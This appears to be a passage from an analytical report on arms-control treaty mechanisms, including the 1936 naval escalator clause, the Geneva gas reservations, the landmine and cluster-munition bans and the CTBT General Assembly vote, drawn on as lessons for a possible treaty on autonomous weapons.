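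Article 4(2) was the simplest to apply, because anyone could check whether a state had agreed by a certain date. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* records that early in 1937 Britain planned to tell Japan that the other naval powers had accepted 14-inch guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan refused. According to *NAVAL BUILDING*, a news report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, it gave the same reason as it had in London, that it rejected qualitative limits without quantitative ones.

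The limit therefore rose to 16 inches. In June the United States asked all the Washington powers to keep to 14 inches anyway, explaining that it had to choose guns for two battleships already under construction. The request, made in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, failed, and the United States gave the ships 16-inch guns.

The higher limit was of little use to Britain. It needed new battleships quickly, and a redesign for heavier guns would have delayed them by about eighteen months, so it completed the *King George V* class with 14-inch guns. American designers had allowed for heavier guns in the *North Carolina* class, but they had planned its armour to resist 14-inch shells, so the finished ships could not withstand guns as powerful as their own.

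Article 25 set out a more elaborate procedure. A party that wanted to exceed the limits had to notify the others of exactly what it proposed and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, all of them could exceed the limits three months after the first notice, including those that had given no notice. If the consultations failed, there would be no limit on the size of battleships.

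Under the article, each party could decide for itself whether its security required a departure and how large that departure should be. But the article applied only "in the event of" an oversized ship, and it did not say who would decide whether such a ship existed. Articles 6(2) and 26 avoided this problem by making a party's own opinion the test.

### Proving the trigger

Japan was already under suspicion in December 1936, when *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. Grew, the American ambassador, had been told in confidence by his British colleague that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Grew's own attaché had no direct information about the tests, and he doubted that Japanese officials would reveal anything about their programme.

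On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States each sent Japan a note. Two days later Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, described it to Parliament, citing "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or intended to build capital ships and cruisers over the limits (Hansard, 1938). Unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, the three governments would resume their freedom of action.

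On 12 February, Japan refused to give details of its naval building plans. In its reply, summarised in Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, it objected that the notes it had received implied it was violating treaties it had not signed. It also argued that keeping plans secret did not logically imply building oversized ships. In an accompanying statement, it added that a country with smaller armaments could not risk disclosing them. According to Hansard, Eden told Parliament that Japan had also refused to consult on future limits.

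As a non-party, Japan had the right to keep its building plans secret. It was also correct that its silence did not prove it was building ships over the limit, because a weaker navy may hide its plans whatever they are. But a government that was building 35,000-ton ships could easily have said so and settled the matter, so Japan's silence was some evidence that its ships were larger.

The Japanese ambassador in London briefly sought a way out, asking the Foreign Office on his own initiative what assurances would be enough. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported the answer on 1 March. Japan would have to declare that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the limits while the treaty lasted. It would also have to state its maximum tonnages and gun calibres and give warning of any change. In return it could receive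 similar information, and nobody would need to publish the figures. The terms were generous in that they included no inspection, but nothing came of them.

At the same meeting, the French representative read a statement that his government had been unable to establish "with certainty" that Japan was building such ships. The Americans had the same doubt. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Secretary of State Hull (1938) wrote on 8 March that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". He saw no "completely convincing evidence" that a non-party had authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, but he believed that Japan's refusal to give information affected American security.

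Officials in Washington had already argued about how to proceed. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the navy wanted to use Article 25 and to act alone, so that no outside agreement would restrict it. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, wanted to act together with Britain. He thought it would be a mistake for the United States to be the first to destroy a kind of limitation it had largely invented. He also preferred Article 26, on changed circumstances, because the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built the ships.

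Davis's approach was legally safer, but it would not have allowed the navy to build what it wanted, a battleship of more than 35,000 tons. Article 26 released a party only from its building programme for the current year, so the party could order more ships or different ones, but it needed Article 25 to exceed the tonnage limit.

By mid-March the State Department had agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties preferred it, though Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, still thought Article 26 less vulnerable. To deal with the missing evidence, he suggested stating that Japan's refusal to provide information left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports that it was building or had authorised oversized ships.

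Britain and the United States followed this reasoning in the notes they published on 1 April. According to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, Britain said that since Japan would not deny the reports, it had to regard them as "substantially correct". The American note was similar, but the United States claimed freedom over guns as well as tonnage. The Manawatu Times' *Formal Notice* (1938) reported that Britain also registered its use of the clause with the League of Nations.

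The three powers had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Article 25 required an actual ship, but they accepted reports of one together with a refusal to deny them. No party objected. France was the most likely to, but although it doubted the facts, it did not want to slow British or American rearmament. A clause that lets the parties decide when it applies will probably work this way whenever they broadly agree about the danger. Under the treaty, a party that disagreed would have had three months of consultation but no way to stop the others.

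### What Japan was building

The reports were correct. Japan had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* at Kure on 4 November 1937, four months before Hull's telegram, and it laid the keel of a sister ship, the *Musashi*, at Nagasaki in late March 1938. Each had a standard displacement of roughly 64,000 tons, more than 80% over the treaty's limit, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns.

Most estimates had been too low. Navy General Board, a website on naval history, reports that Britain and the United States expected the new Japanese ships to displace at least 43,000 tons. The attachés' 1936 guess of 50,000 tons was closer, and the British information about 18-inch guns was right. To keep the secret, Japan had hung rope screens around the *Musashi*'s slipway and described the guns in official papers as 16-inch weapons, a description American intelligence believed for most of the war.

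After the notes of 1 April, Japanese naval circles warned through a news agency that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the treaty powers actually exceeded 35,000 tons. Japan was already building two such ships, so the warning was false, but the treaty powers could not have known that. If Japan had been keeping to 35,000 tons out of caution, the treaty powers might have led it to build the ships they feared by acting on rumours.

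Germany was also a non-party to the London treaty, although it had accepted the same limits in a separate agreement with Britain. In 1936 it began building the *Bismarck*, which displaced more than 41,000 tons, but it told Britain that the figure was 35,000, and the British Admiralty believed it. Article 25 would have covered the *Bismarck* just as it covered the *Yamato*, but in 1938 nobody invoked it against Germany. The three powers' test could detect a refusal to answer but not a lie, and any escalator clause for autonomous weapons that relied on declarations without inspection would have the same weakness.

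### The protocol of 30 June 1938

The consultations under Article 25 began in London on 12 April. The United States had so far refused to accept any new limit because it did not know what Japan was building. France feared that without a limit the other European navies would start building larger ships, perhaps including larger cruisers. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports the British view that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Admiral Chatfield, who chaired the meeting, pointed out that the American delegation had supplied the wording of Article 25.

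Britain hoped for a limit of about 42,000 tons. On 3 May Hull replied that the United States could accept 45,000 tons but nothing lower, and would keep the existing 16-inch maximum for guns. When the British tried again, Hull told the ambassador to offer them a choice between that figure and no agreement, which would leave each power completely free. He added that the United States had agreed to a limit at all largely because of British arguments.

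The clause's structure explains both results. The duty to consult gave Britain and France three months to argue for a limit, and they persuaded the United States, which had wanted no limit, to accept one of 45,000 tons. But if the talks failed, no limit would apply, so the party that wanted the largest ships could set the number.

On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that replaced 35,000 tons with 45,000. UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) lists it as in force the same day. The original treaty had needed ratification by every signatory and taken sixteen months to enter into force. The protocol could take effect faster because Article 25 already entitled each party to exceed the old limit, and the protocol only restricted a freedom they were about to gain. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India, which had taken no direct part in the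 talks, agreed by official notes.

According to Hansard, Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the powers could agree on. He said that Britain did not intend for the present to build any capital ship over 40,000 tons, and hoped the other European powers would do the same. The two battleships in that year's programme would carry 16-inch guns and not exceed 40,000 tons. Britain began building them in 1939 but never completed them.

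France went further and promised, in a note that the U.S. State Department later published, to keep to the existing limits as long as no other continental European power exceeded them. France did not know that Germany was already exceeding them with the *Bismarck*, which was then under construction.

No single treaty included all the states concerned, so the change to one number also required parallel agreements with states that were outside the London treaty but had similar agreements with Britain. Germany signed a matching protocol on 30 June, and the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938) reported a week later that the Soviet Union had signed one too. According to Kennedy, Britain planned to delay ratifying its agreement with Poland until Poland accepted the new figure. Italy joined the protocol on 2 December.

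### How much the clause achieved

The escalator clause, Article 25, kept the treaty in force among its members. No party left or had to accuse another of a breach, and the limits on carriers and submarines and the duty to exchange information stayed the same. Without the clause, Britain and the United States would have had to keep their battleships to 35,000 tons while Japan built what it liked, repudiate the treaty, or negotiate an amendment with no deadline. The clause's three-month deadline was short for diplomacy and far shorter than the time it takes to build a battleship.

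The clause also let the parties respond in different ways. According to a comment reprinted in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *NAVAL EXPANSION* (1938), American ships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons gave Britain no reason to build the same, since nobody in England could imagine a war with the United States. Britain stayed at 40,000 tons, which was consistent with that view, and raising the limit for everyone did not start a race among friendly powers.

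The clause had no visible effect on Japan, although a threat to match its ships might in theory have persuaded it to hold back. Japan had made its choice before the treaty powers acted, and it kept refusing to give information. Hansard records that when a member of Parliament asked in July whether Britain would start talks with Japan to avoid the larger ships, R. A. Butler, a junior minister, replied that this would achieve nothing. Such a threat can deter a state only if it believes its shipbuilding will be discovered, and Japan had good reason to think that its own would not be.

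The new limit was also too low to match the *Yamato*. It allowed 45,000 tons, about 19,000 tons less than the Japanese ship, and kept guns at 16 inches against the *Yamato*'s 18.1. The Americans were slow to use it. In August 1938, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Reaction To War Clouds; Impressive Building Programme*, observers expected President Roosevelt to approve 45,000-ton ships if he was satisfied that Japan was exceeding the limits. The lack of evidence, which the lawyers had got around in March, was still delaying the decision to build. The first American battleship designed to the new limit, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943, fourteen months after the *Yamato*.

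Britain invoked Article 24 to suspend its treaty obligations on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, in a note that the U.S. State Department (1939) passed on. The revised limit had lasted fourteen months, too short to show whether the parties would have kept raising it. Article 25 provided no way to lower it again, although another article provided for consultations in 1940 on whether smaller ships or guns might be possible.

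### The gas reservations of 1925

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt with the same fear by releasing states from their obligations only in wartime and only against particular enemies. It prohibits the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, but not their production or possession. Several dozen states, among them Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Under the usual reservation, the state would be bound only toward other parties, and it would cease to be bound toward any enemy that used the prohibited weapons or, in many versions, whose allies did.

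The first part added little, because the protocol already bound its parties only "as between themselves", much as Article 7(1) of the CCW does. The second part turned a ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first, which gave governments a reason to keep stocks of gas weapons and continue developing them.

The reservations were simpler to use than Article 25. They required no notice, consultation or waiting period. They were triggered by an attack, which is usually easier to establish than a secret building programme, although governments do dispute reports of gas attacks. They also left the ban in place toward every other state, which was impossible with a release from limits on ship size.

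It is harder to judge whether the threat of retaliation worked. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other in battle. Churchill publicly warned in 1942 that Britain would answer a German gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on Germany. Fear of retaliation probably contributed to this restraint, but so did the practical drawbacks of gas for a fast-moving army. The protocol gave much less protection to states that could not retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. All four states were parties to the protocol. Iraq had made a reservation, but it did not permit Iraq to use gas first.

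Later treaties removed most of the reason for the reservations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the possession of biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the possession of chemical weapons and prohibited their use "under any circumstances", which excludes retaliation. When the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975, it reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones. Britain gave up its reservation on biological weapons in 1991 and the rest in 2002. France withdrew its reservations in 1996 and Russia in 2001.

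Some states still have reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol on file, and the UN General Assembly regularly calls on them to withdraw those reservations. An old reservation no longer permits a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention to use gas, because the later treaty binds it separately. A state can also withdraw its reservation without asking the other parties. The 1925 prohibition therefore became stricter one state at a time, without any amendment to its text.

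## Landmines and cluster munitions: amending a protocol, then making a separate treaty

In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its protocol on landmines. Many states thought the new version was still too weak, and nineteen months later more than 120 signed a separate treaty banning antipersonnel mines. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions also negotiated their own treaty outside the CCW, concluding it in 2008. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite both treaties as models, and both are old enough to provide some evidence of how a ban affects states that refuse to join.

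### The amended mine protocol of 1996

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, so nobody decides at that moment whom it will hit. The CCW's original 1980 mine protocol prohibited armies from directing mines at civilians or using them indiscriminately, but it applied only to wars between states and a few wars of national liberation. Much of the harm in the early 1990s came from civil wars. The protocol also permitted plastic mines that metal detectors could not find and mines that stayed active for decades.

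A conference to review the convention opened in Vienna in September 1995. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference* records that 44 parties attended and 40 non-parties observed. In three weeks the parties agreed on a new protocol banning blinding laser weapons, but not on mines. They needed two more sessions, in Geneva, before adopting the amended mine protocol by consensus on 3 May 1996.

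Much of the resistance to stricter rules came from states with large stocks of old mines, notably China and Russia, which did not want to replace or modify them quickly. The text that they and the others accepted, which the ICRC reproduces, made four main changes:

- The protocol now covers civil wars on a party's territory and binds every side in them, including rebel groups, which cannot join treaties.
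- Armies may not use antipersonnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. Each mine must give a signal at least as strong as eight grams of iron.
- Antipersonnel mines must destroy themselves after a time, unless soldiers lay them by hand in a marked, fenced and guarded area and clear them before leaving.
- Parties may not transfer prohibited mines to anyone, or any mines to armed groups. They may supply antipersonnel mines to a state outside the protocol only if it agrees to apply the protocol.

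The self-destruction rule allows up to 10% of the mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but a backup, such as a battery that runs out, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines from aircraft, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days.

To win over the reluctant states, the protocol let them defer the detectability and self-destruction rules for their existing mines for up to nine years, as China and Russia did. States could keep using these mines in the meantime but could not export them, and the parties promised to observe the ban on transferring prohibited mines even before the protocol entered into force. The protocol provides for annual meetings and reports but not inspections.

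The amended landmine protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, thirty-one months after its adoption. In December 2001 the CCW parties made a simpler change, amending Article 1 of the convention so that its other protocols would also apply in civil wars. That amendment took until May 2004 to enter into force. It lets later protocols set their own scope, so the drafters of a protocol on autonomous weapons could exclude civil wars. If they said nothing about scope, the protocol would cover civil wars for any state that had accepted the amendment.

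### The Ottawa treaty

By the time of the Vienna conference, the ICRC, the UN children's and refugee agencies and the UN secretary-general all wanted a total ban on antipersonnel mines. So did the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that had promoted the idea. But major military powers rejected a ban, so it could not pass by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which urges states to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, describes how they did this for mines.

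In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of them by inviting them back at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Governments discussed the text at meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, and negotiated the final version in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a ban that year could participate fully in Oslo, and the others could only observe. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide substantive matters, but the conference never needed to vote.

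The United States asked for an exception to keep its mines in Korea and for a looser definition of the banned weapons. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got both, but the Oslo negotiations did not require consensus. The United States stayed out, and the other states adopted a ban without exceptions on 18 September 1997. Parties may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

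Negotiators finished the treaty more than a year after the amended protocol, but it entered into force only three months after the protocol did, on 1 March 1999. Because it was a new treaty and not an amendment to the CCW, its supporters did not need the consent of the other CCW parties. The amended protocol remained in force alongside it.

### The cluster munitions ban

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off on landing and can kill people years later, much as mines do. The 2003 CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war dealt with clearing unexploded weapons but did not restrict cluster munitions.

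At the CCW's 2006 review conference, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, a group of parties proposed negotiating a protocol on them. Several others objected, so the proposal failed. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start talks outside the CCW, and these closely followed the Ottawa model. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo agreed to conclude a ban by the end of 2008, and in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. According to Human Rights Watch, more than half the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the process, but China, Russia and the United States did not.

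Some states in Dublin were military allies of the United States and worried that a ban would prevent joint operations. Article 21 of the convention therefore lets parties fight alongside a non-party that uses cluster munitions, provided they do not use the weapons themselves or expressly request their use when they control the choice of munitions. It also requires parties to try to dissuade non-parties from using cluster munitions. Article 21 made it easier for allies to join, but it also lets them benefit from the banned weapons in a shared war.

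### The failed protocol of 2011

The CCW parties continued to discuss cluster munitions after Dublin because most of the largest holders had stayed out of the new convention. In November 2011 they considered a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have allowed newer ones if no more than 1% of their bomblets failed to explode, or if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism. States could have waited up to twelve years before applying the rules to newer munitions that met neither condition.

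The United States strongly supported the draft, and China, India and Russia were prepared to accept it. The United States argued that the states outside the Dublin convention held 85% to 90% of the world's cluster munitions and would not join it. Even a partial ban would have required those states to give up large numbers of old weapons. The parties to the convention would have lost nothing, since they would have remained bound by its stricter rules.

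About fifty states, the ICRC and the Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign behind the 2008 ban, opposed the text. They objected that states had never before adopted a humanitarian rule weaker than one already in force. They thought the protocol would legally approve newer cluster munitions, which many governments were beginning to regard as unacceptable. They also doubted that a weapon that passed a 1% test would perform as well in battle, and pointed out that munitions from before 1980 were nearing the end of their useful life anyway. The conference ended without agreement.

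In this case it was supporters of a ban who used the consensus rule to block the draft protocol. Their fear that it would legitimise the weapons is hard to test, but its long deferral period does weaken the case for it. If the protocol had entered into force in 2013, states could have kept using many non-compliant weapons until 2025. For the first three years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, its ban on use would have most clearly affected munitions more than forty years old. But Russia and the United States would have accepted some limits that others could hold them to, whereas now neither is bound by a treaty that deals specifically with cluster munitions.

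### Four states under different mine rules

As a result, a state may have accepted all, some or none of the three agreements on mines: the Ottawa treaty, the amended protocol and the 1980 protocol. Ukraine has accepted all three. Russia has accepted both versions of the protocol but not the Ottawa treaty, Cuba only the 1980 version, and Myanmar none of them. The rules in a war between any two of these states would be as follows.

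| States at war | Text they share | What they owe each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | Amended protocol | Use only detectable antipersonnel mines, and only self-destructing ones outside guarded areas; record and later clear minefields |
| Ukraine and Cuba | 1980 protocol | Not target civilians or use mines indiscriminately; record planned minefields |
| Russia and Cuba | 1980 protocol | The same |
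| Ukraine and Myanmar | None | Only the customary rules of war, which protect civilians |
| Russia and Myanmar | None | The same |
| Cuba and Myanmar | None | The same |

Ukraine's strictest duty comes from the Ottawa treaty, in which it promised the other parties never to use antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. The table leaves this duty out because Ukraine does not owe it to any of the other three states. Laying an antipersonnel mine against Russia would still break the promise, so Russia stands to benefit from the ban even though it has not joined the treaty and cannot invoke it.

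Which version of the protocol binds each pair of states matters less in a civil war. Most of Myanmar's mine casualties come from fighting between its army and armed groups within the country. If Myanmar accepted the amended protocol, both sides would have to follow it, whereas the original 1980 protocol would not cover the fighting.

### Effects of the mine ban on non-parties

Supporters of the Ottawa treaty argue that it has stigmatised mines so strongly that even states outside it have changed their behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from the Landmine Monitor, an annual report by the campaign that promoted the treaty. The campaign has an interest in showing that the ban works, but it also publishes a good deal of evidence to the contrary.

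Trade provides the strongest support. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* found no conclusive evidence that any state had transferred antipersonnel mines to another between 1999 and late 2024. At least nine non-parties, including China, India, Russia and the United States, had formally suspended exports. However, the United States did so in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, and many of the nine had also accepted the amended protocol's limits on transfers. The campaign against mines probably contributed to this restraint, but the treaty cannot explain all of it.

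More than 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. Only four of the states that stopped were outside the treaty in 2025: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The number of states outside the treaty that produce mines or reserve the right to do so has since risen from 12 to 15, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest Landmine Monitor. The 15 include Poland, which has just left the treaty.

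The campaign estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million antipersonnel mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million, but about 105 million of that apparent drop of 110 million comes from a revised estimate for China. The campaign cut its estimate for China from 110 million to under 5 million after China announced the lower figure in 2014, and nobody outside China knows how China counted. The treaty's effect on its own parties is much clearer, since they have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

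The ban has had little visible effect on wartime use by several non-parties. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, including the POM-3, which it developed long after the Ottawa treaty. Iran and North Korea also used antipersonnel mines in the latest reporting period.

Ukraine is a party to the Ottawa treaty, so its conduct helps show whether the treaty restrains members when they fight a state that has not joined. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has used and produced mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones. One Ukrainian group said on social media that the mines it was making for drones had no self-destruct mechanism. Dropping those mines would breach both the Ottawa treaty and the amended protocol,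 and Ukraine has a direct obligation to Russia to follow the protocol.

American policy on landmines has changed repeatedly. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again after President Biden renewed the restrictions in 2022. In 2024, Biden's government sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. The amended protocol, which both countries had accepted, permits a transfer if the mines meet its standards, and American officials said these mines would soon become inactive. The Ottawa treaty nevertheless prohibited Ukraine from receiving them. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration reversed the earlier limits on mine use.

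The United States may also have scattered mines from aircraft in Iran in March 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes this claim to the investigative group Bellingcat, which relied on satellite imagery, and says the White House would not comment. The Landmine Monitor refers to antivehicle mines, which the Ottawa treaty does not ban. The amended protocol restricts them, but Iran has not joined the CCW, so the protocol's rules would not apply between the two countries.

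Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Half of them were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which is a party to the ban. These totals are a poor measure of the ban's effect because they include victims of old explosives and of mines that armed groups make themselves. In Syria, many people were hurt as they returned to contaminated land after the war. The rise in casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines is more worrying for the ban. They tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest number since 2011.

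### Effects of the cluster munitions ban

The contrast between parties and non-parties is sharper for cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of the convention's 112 parties since its adoption in 2008. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, five non-parties used them: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025.

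This contrast must come partly from which states chose to join, because a government that expects to need a weapon is less likely to ban it. The ban may still restrain some states that would otherwise be tempted to use the weapon. Thailand, which belongs to the landmine ban but not the cluster munitions ban, used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025. New mines also appeared along their border, but the Landmine Monitor could not confirm who had laid them.

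In 2022 Human Rights Watch wrote that many non-parties were phasing out cluster munitions, but in 2026 it reported signs of production in nine countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but it has since agreed a three-year contract to supply the United States. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) counts 18 states that produce the weapons or reserve the right to.

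The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). More may follow, since Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that the State Department informed Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

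The two bans seem to have encouraged some peacetime restraint among non-parties, especially in the mine trade, but governments have often abandoned that restraint when they wanted the weapons for a war. Voluntary restraint is also easier to reverse than a treaty obligation. The United States changed its mine policy by executive decision, while a party to either ban would have to withdraw formally or break the treaty.

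### The same route for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch proposed in 2022 that states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, either independently or through the UN General Assembly. It wanted them to copy what it saw as the strengths of the earlier talks by committing to a binding treaty from the start, deciding by vote if necessary, working to a deadline, and involving campaigners and international organisations. It argued that such a treaty would not lack legitimacy, because the Ottawa treaty had attracted more parties than the CCW. The Ottawa treaty still has more, with 162 parties to the CCW's 128, but the cluster munitions ban has only 112.

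The main objection is that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would stay out. Human Rights Watch answers that every state could take part if it accepted the goal, and that a strong treaty would stigmatise the weapons even among non-parties. The first answer does little to meet the objection, because Russia and the United States oppose the goal itself. Evidence from the mine trade gives the second some support, but evidence from wartime use gives it much less. States would probably resist the stigma more with autonomous weapons, because many armies could do without antipersonnel mines by the 1990s, whereas several major powers expect autonomous weapons to become central to how they fight.

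A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to monitor. Researchers can often identify a mine or a cluster bomblet from a photograph of its remains, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or software chose the target. Mines and autonomous weapons can also overlap. According to the Landmine Monitor, the designers of the POM-3 mine claimed in 2015 that its sensor could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. The Ottawa treaty bans such a mine whether or not the claim is true, because the ban depends on what sets off the mine. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish civilians would encourage developers to make similar claims.

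Despite these difficulties, a treaty without the major powers could still be useful. It would bind its parties, many of which might otherwise buy or build the weapons one day. They could also refuse to supply weapons or specialised components to states outside the treaty, or, like the parties to the amended mine protocol, supply them only to states that agreed to follow the same rules. The effect of these restrictions would depend on how many important suppliers joined.

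The order of the agreements may matter as much as the choice of forum. With mines, states finished the weaker protocol first and the ban second, so China, India, Russia and the United States all accepted some rules. With cluster munitions, the ban came first, and its supporters then blocked the weaker protocol. If a group of states concluded a strict treaty on autonomous weapons before the CCW experts finish their work in 2028, they might likewise reject a modest protocol later.

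Waiting until 2028 would keep that possibility open, but it makes sense only if there is a fair chance that Russia and the United States will accept any binding protocol. The Ottawa and Oslo processes each took little more than a year, so a similar effort could still produce a treaty by 2030. Human Rights Watch argues against waiting because developers would use the time to perfect the weapons and begin selling them. More states would then have arsenals to give up and would be harder to persuade to join.

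## The nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty: moving a blocked text to the General Assembly

If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons keep working in Geneva until 2028 and one state then blocks the text, they could take it to the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote and no veto. States have done this with two treaties, the nuclear test ban of 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. In both cases, negotiators working by consensus finished a text, but one or a few states objected. Supporters then took the same text to the Assembly with a resolution to adopt it and open it for signature. The Assembly's vote settled the wording, and each state then decided whether to join.

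### The vote of September 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes. States negotiated it from 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of about 60 members that decides by consensus. RFE/RL (1996) reported that on 20 August 1996 India rejected the draft and said it would veto sending it to the General Assembly.

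India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, explained the objection ten days later in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). India wanted the treaty to require its parties to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period and to end weapons development that did not involve explosions. Without this, Shah argued, the treaty would only stop weapons from spreading to more countries, while the nuclear powers went on improving theirs. The American negotiator called India insincere and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. In response to such suspicions, Shah said India would continue the moratorium it had observed since its only test, in 1974. India tested again in May 1998, under a new government.

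The Assembly had left itself a way around a veto in December 1995, when it declared itself ready to reopen its debate on a test ban before its next annual session in order to endorse a text. Australia relied on this when it wrote to the Assembly's president on 22 August 1996, two days after India's announcement, to request a meeting. The record of that meeting, the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996), shows that the Assembly reopened the item without objection on 9 September. Australia then introduced a resolution with 126 sponsors.

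Because the Conference had not forwarded the treaty, Australia submitted the text to the General Assembly. Its ambassador, Richard Butler, stressed that the text was identical to the Geneva draft and asked the Assembly to adopt it unchanged. Few governments liked the whole text, so one amendment could have led to many others. China listed four shortcomings, two of them in the rules on inspections, but supported the text as it stood.

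Butler and Shah disagreed about whether the move was legitimate. Butler argued that the Assembly had set up the Conference, approved its budget and unanimously asked it for this treaty. He said that any state could refuse to join but could not stop others from joining. Shah answered that the Conference's rules required consensus, and that bypassing them meant discarding them. He also read the 1995 resolution as allowing the Assembly to endorse only a text that the Conference had approved. His reading of the resolution was plausible, but the consensus rule governed only the Conference's decisions. The Assembly's members can adopt any treaty text put before them.

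On 10 September, 158 states in the Assembly voted in favour, 3 voted against (Bhutan, India and Libya) and 5 abstained, according to the official voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). Shah had said that a matter of international peace and security needed a two-thirds majority, and the result far exceeded it. All five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) voted in favour.

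Australia and China insisted that the procedure should not set a precedent. *The application of consensus in multilateral disarmament processes*, a survey of voting practice, reports that Russia said the same in a letter before the vote. China and Russia took this position because they wanted to keep their vetoes in the Conference. The statements could not bind the Assembly, which adopted another blocked treaty in 2013.

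### A second veto for 44 states

The vote overcame India's veto over the adoption of the test ban, but the text lets any of 44 states keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone by not ratifying it. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force only after all 44, which are listed in an annex, have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors.

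Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a rule of this kind because they did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. According to Shah, the negotiators changed the article after India announced that it could not sign. India then proposed using the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which required 65 ratifications from any states. That rule would have let the others go ahead without India, but they rejected it. Shah complained that they had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

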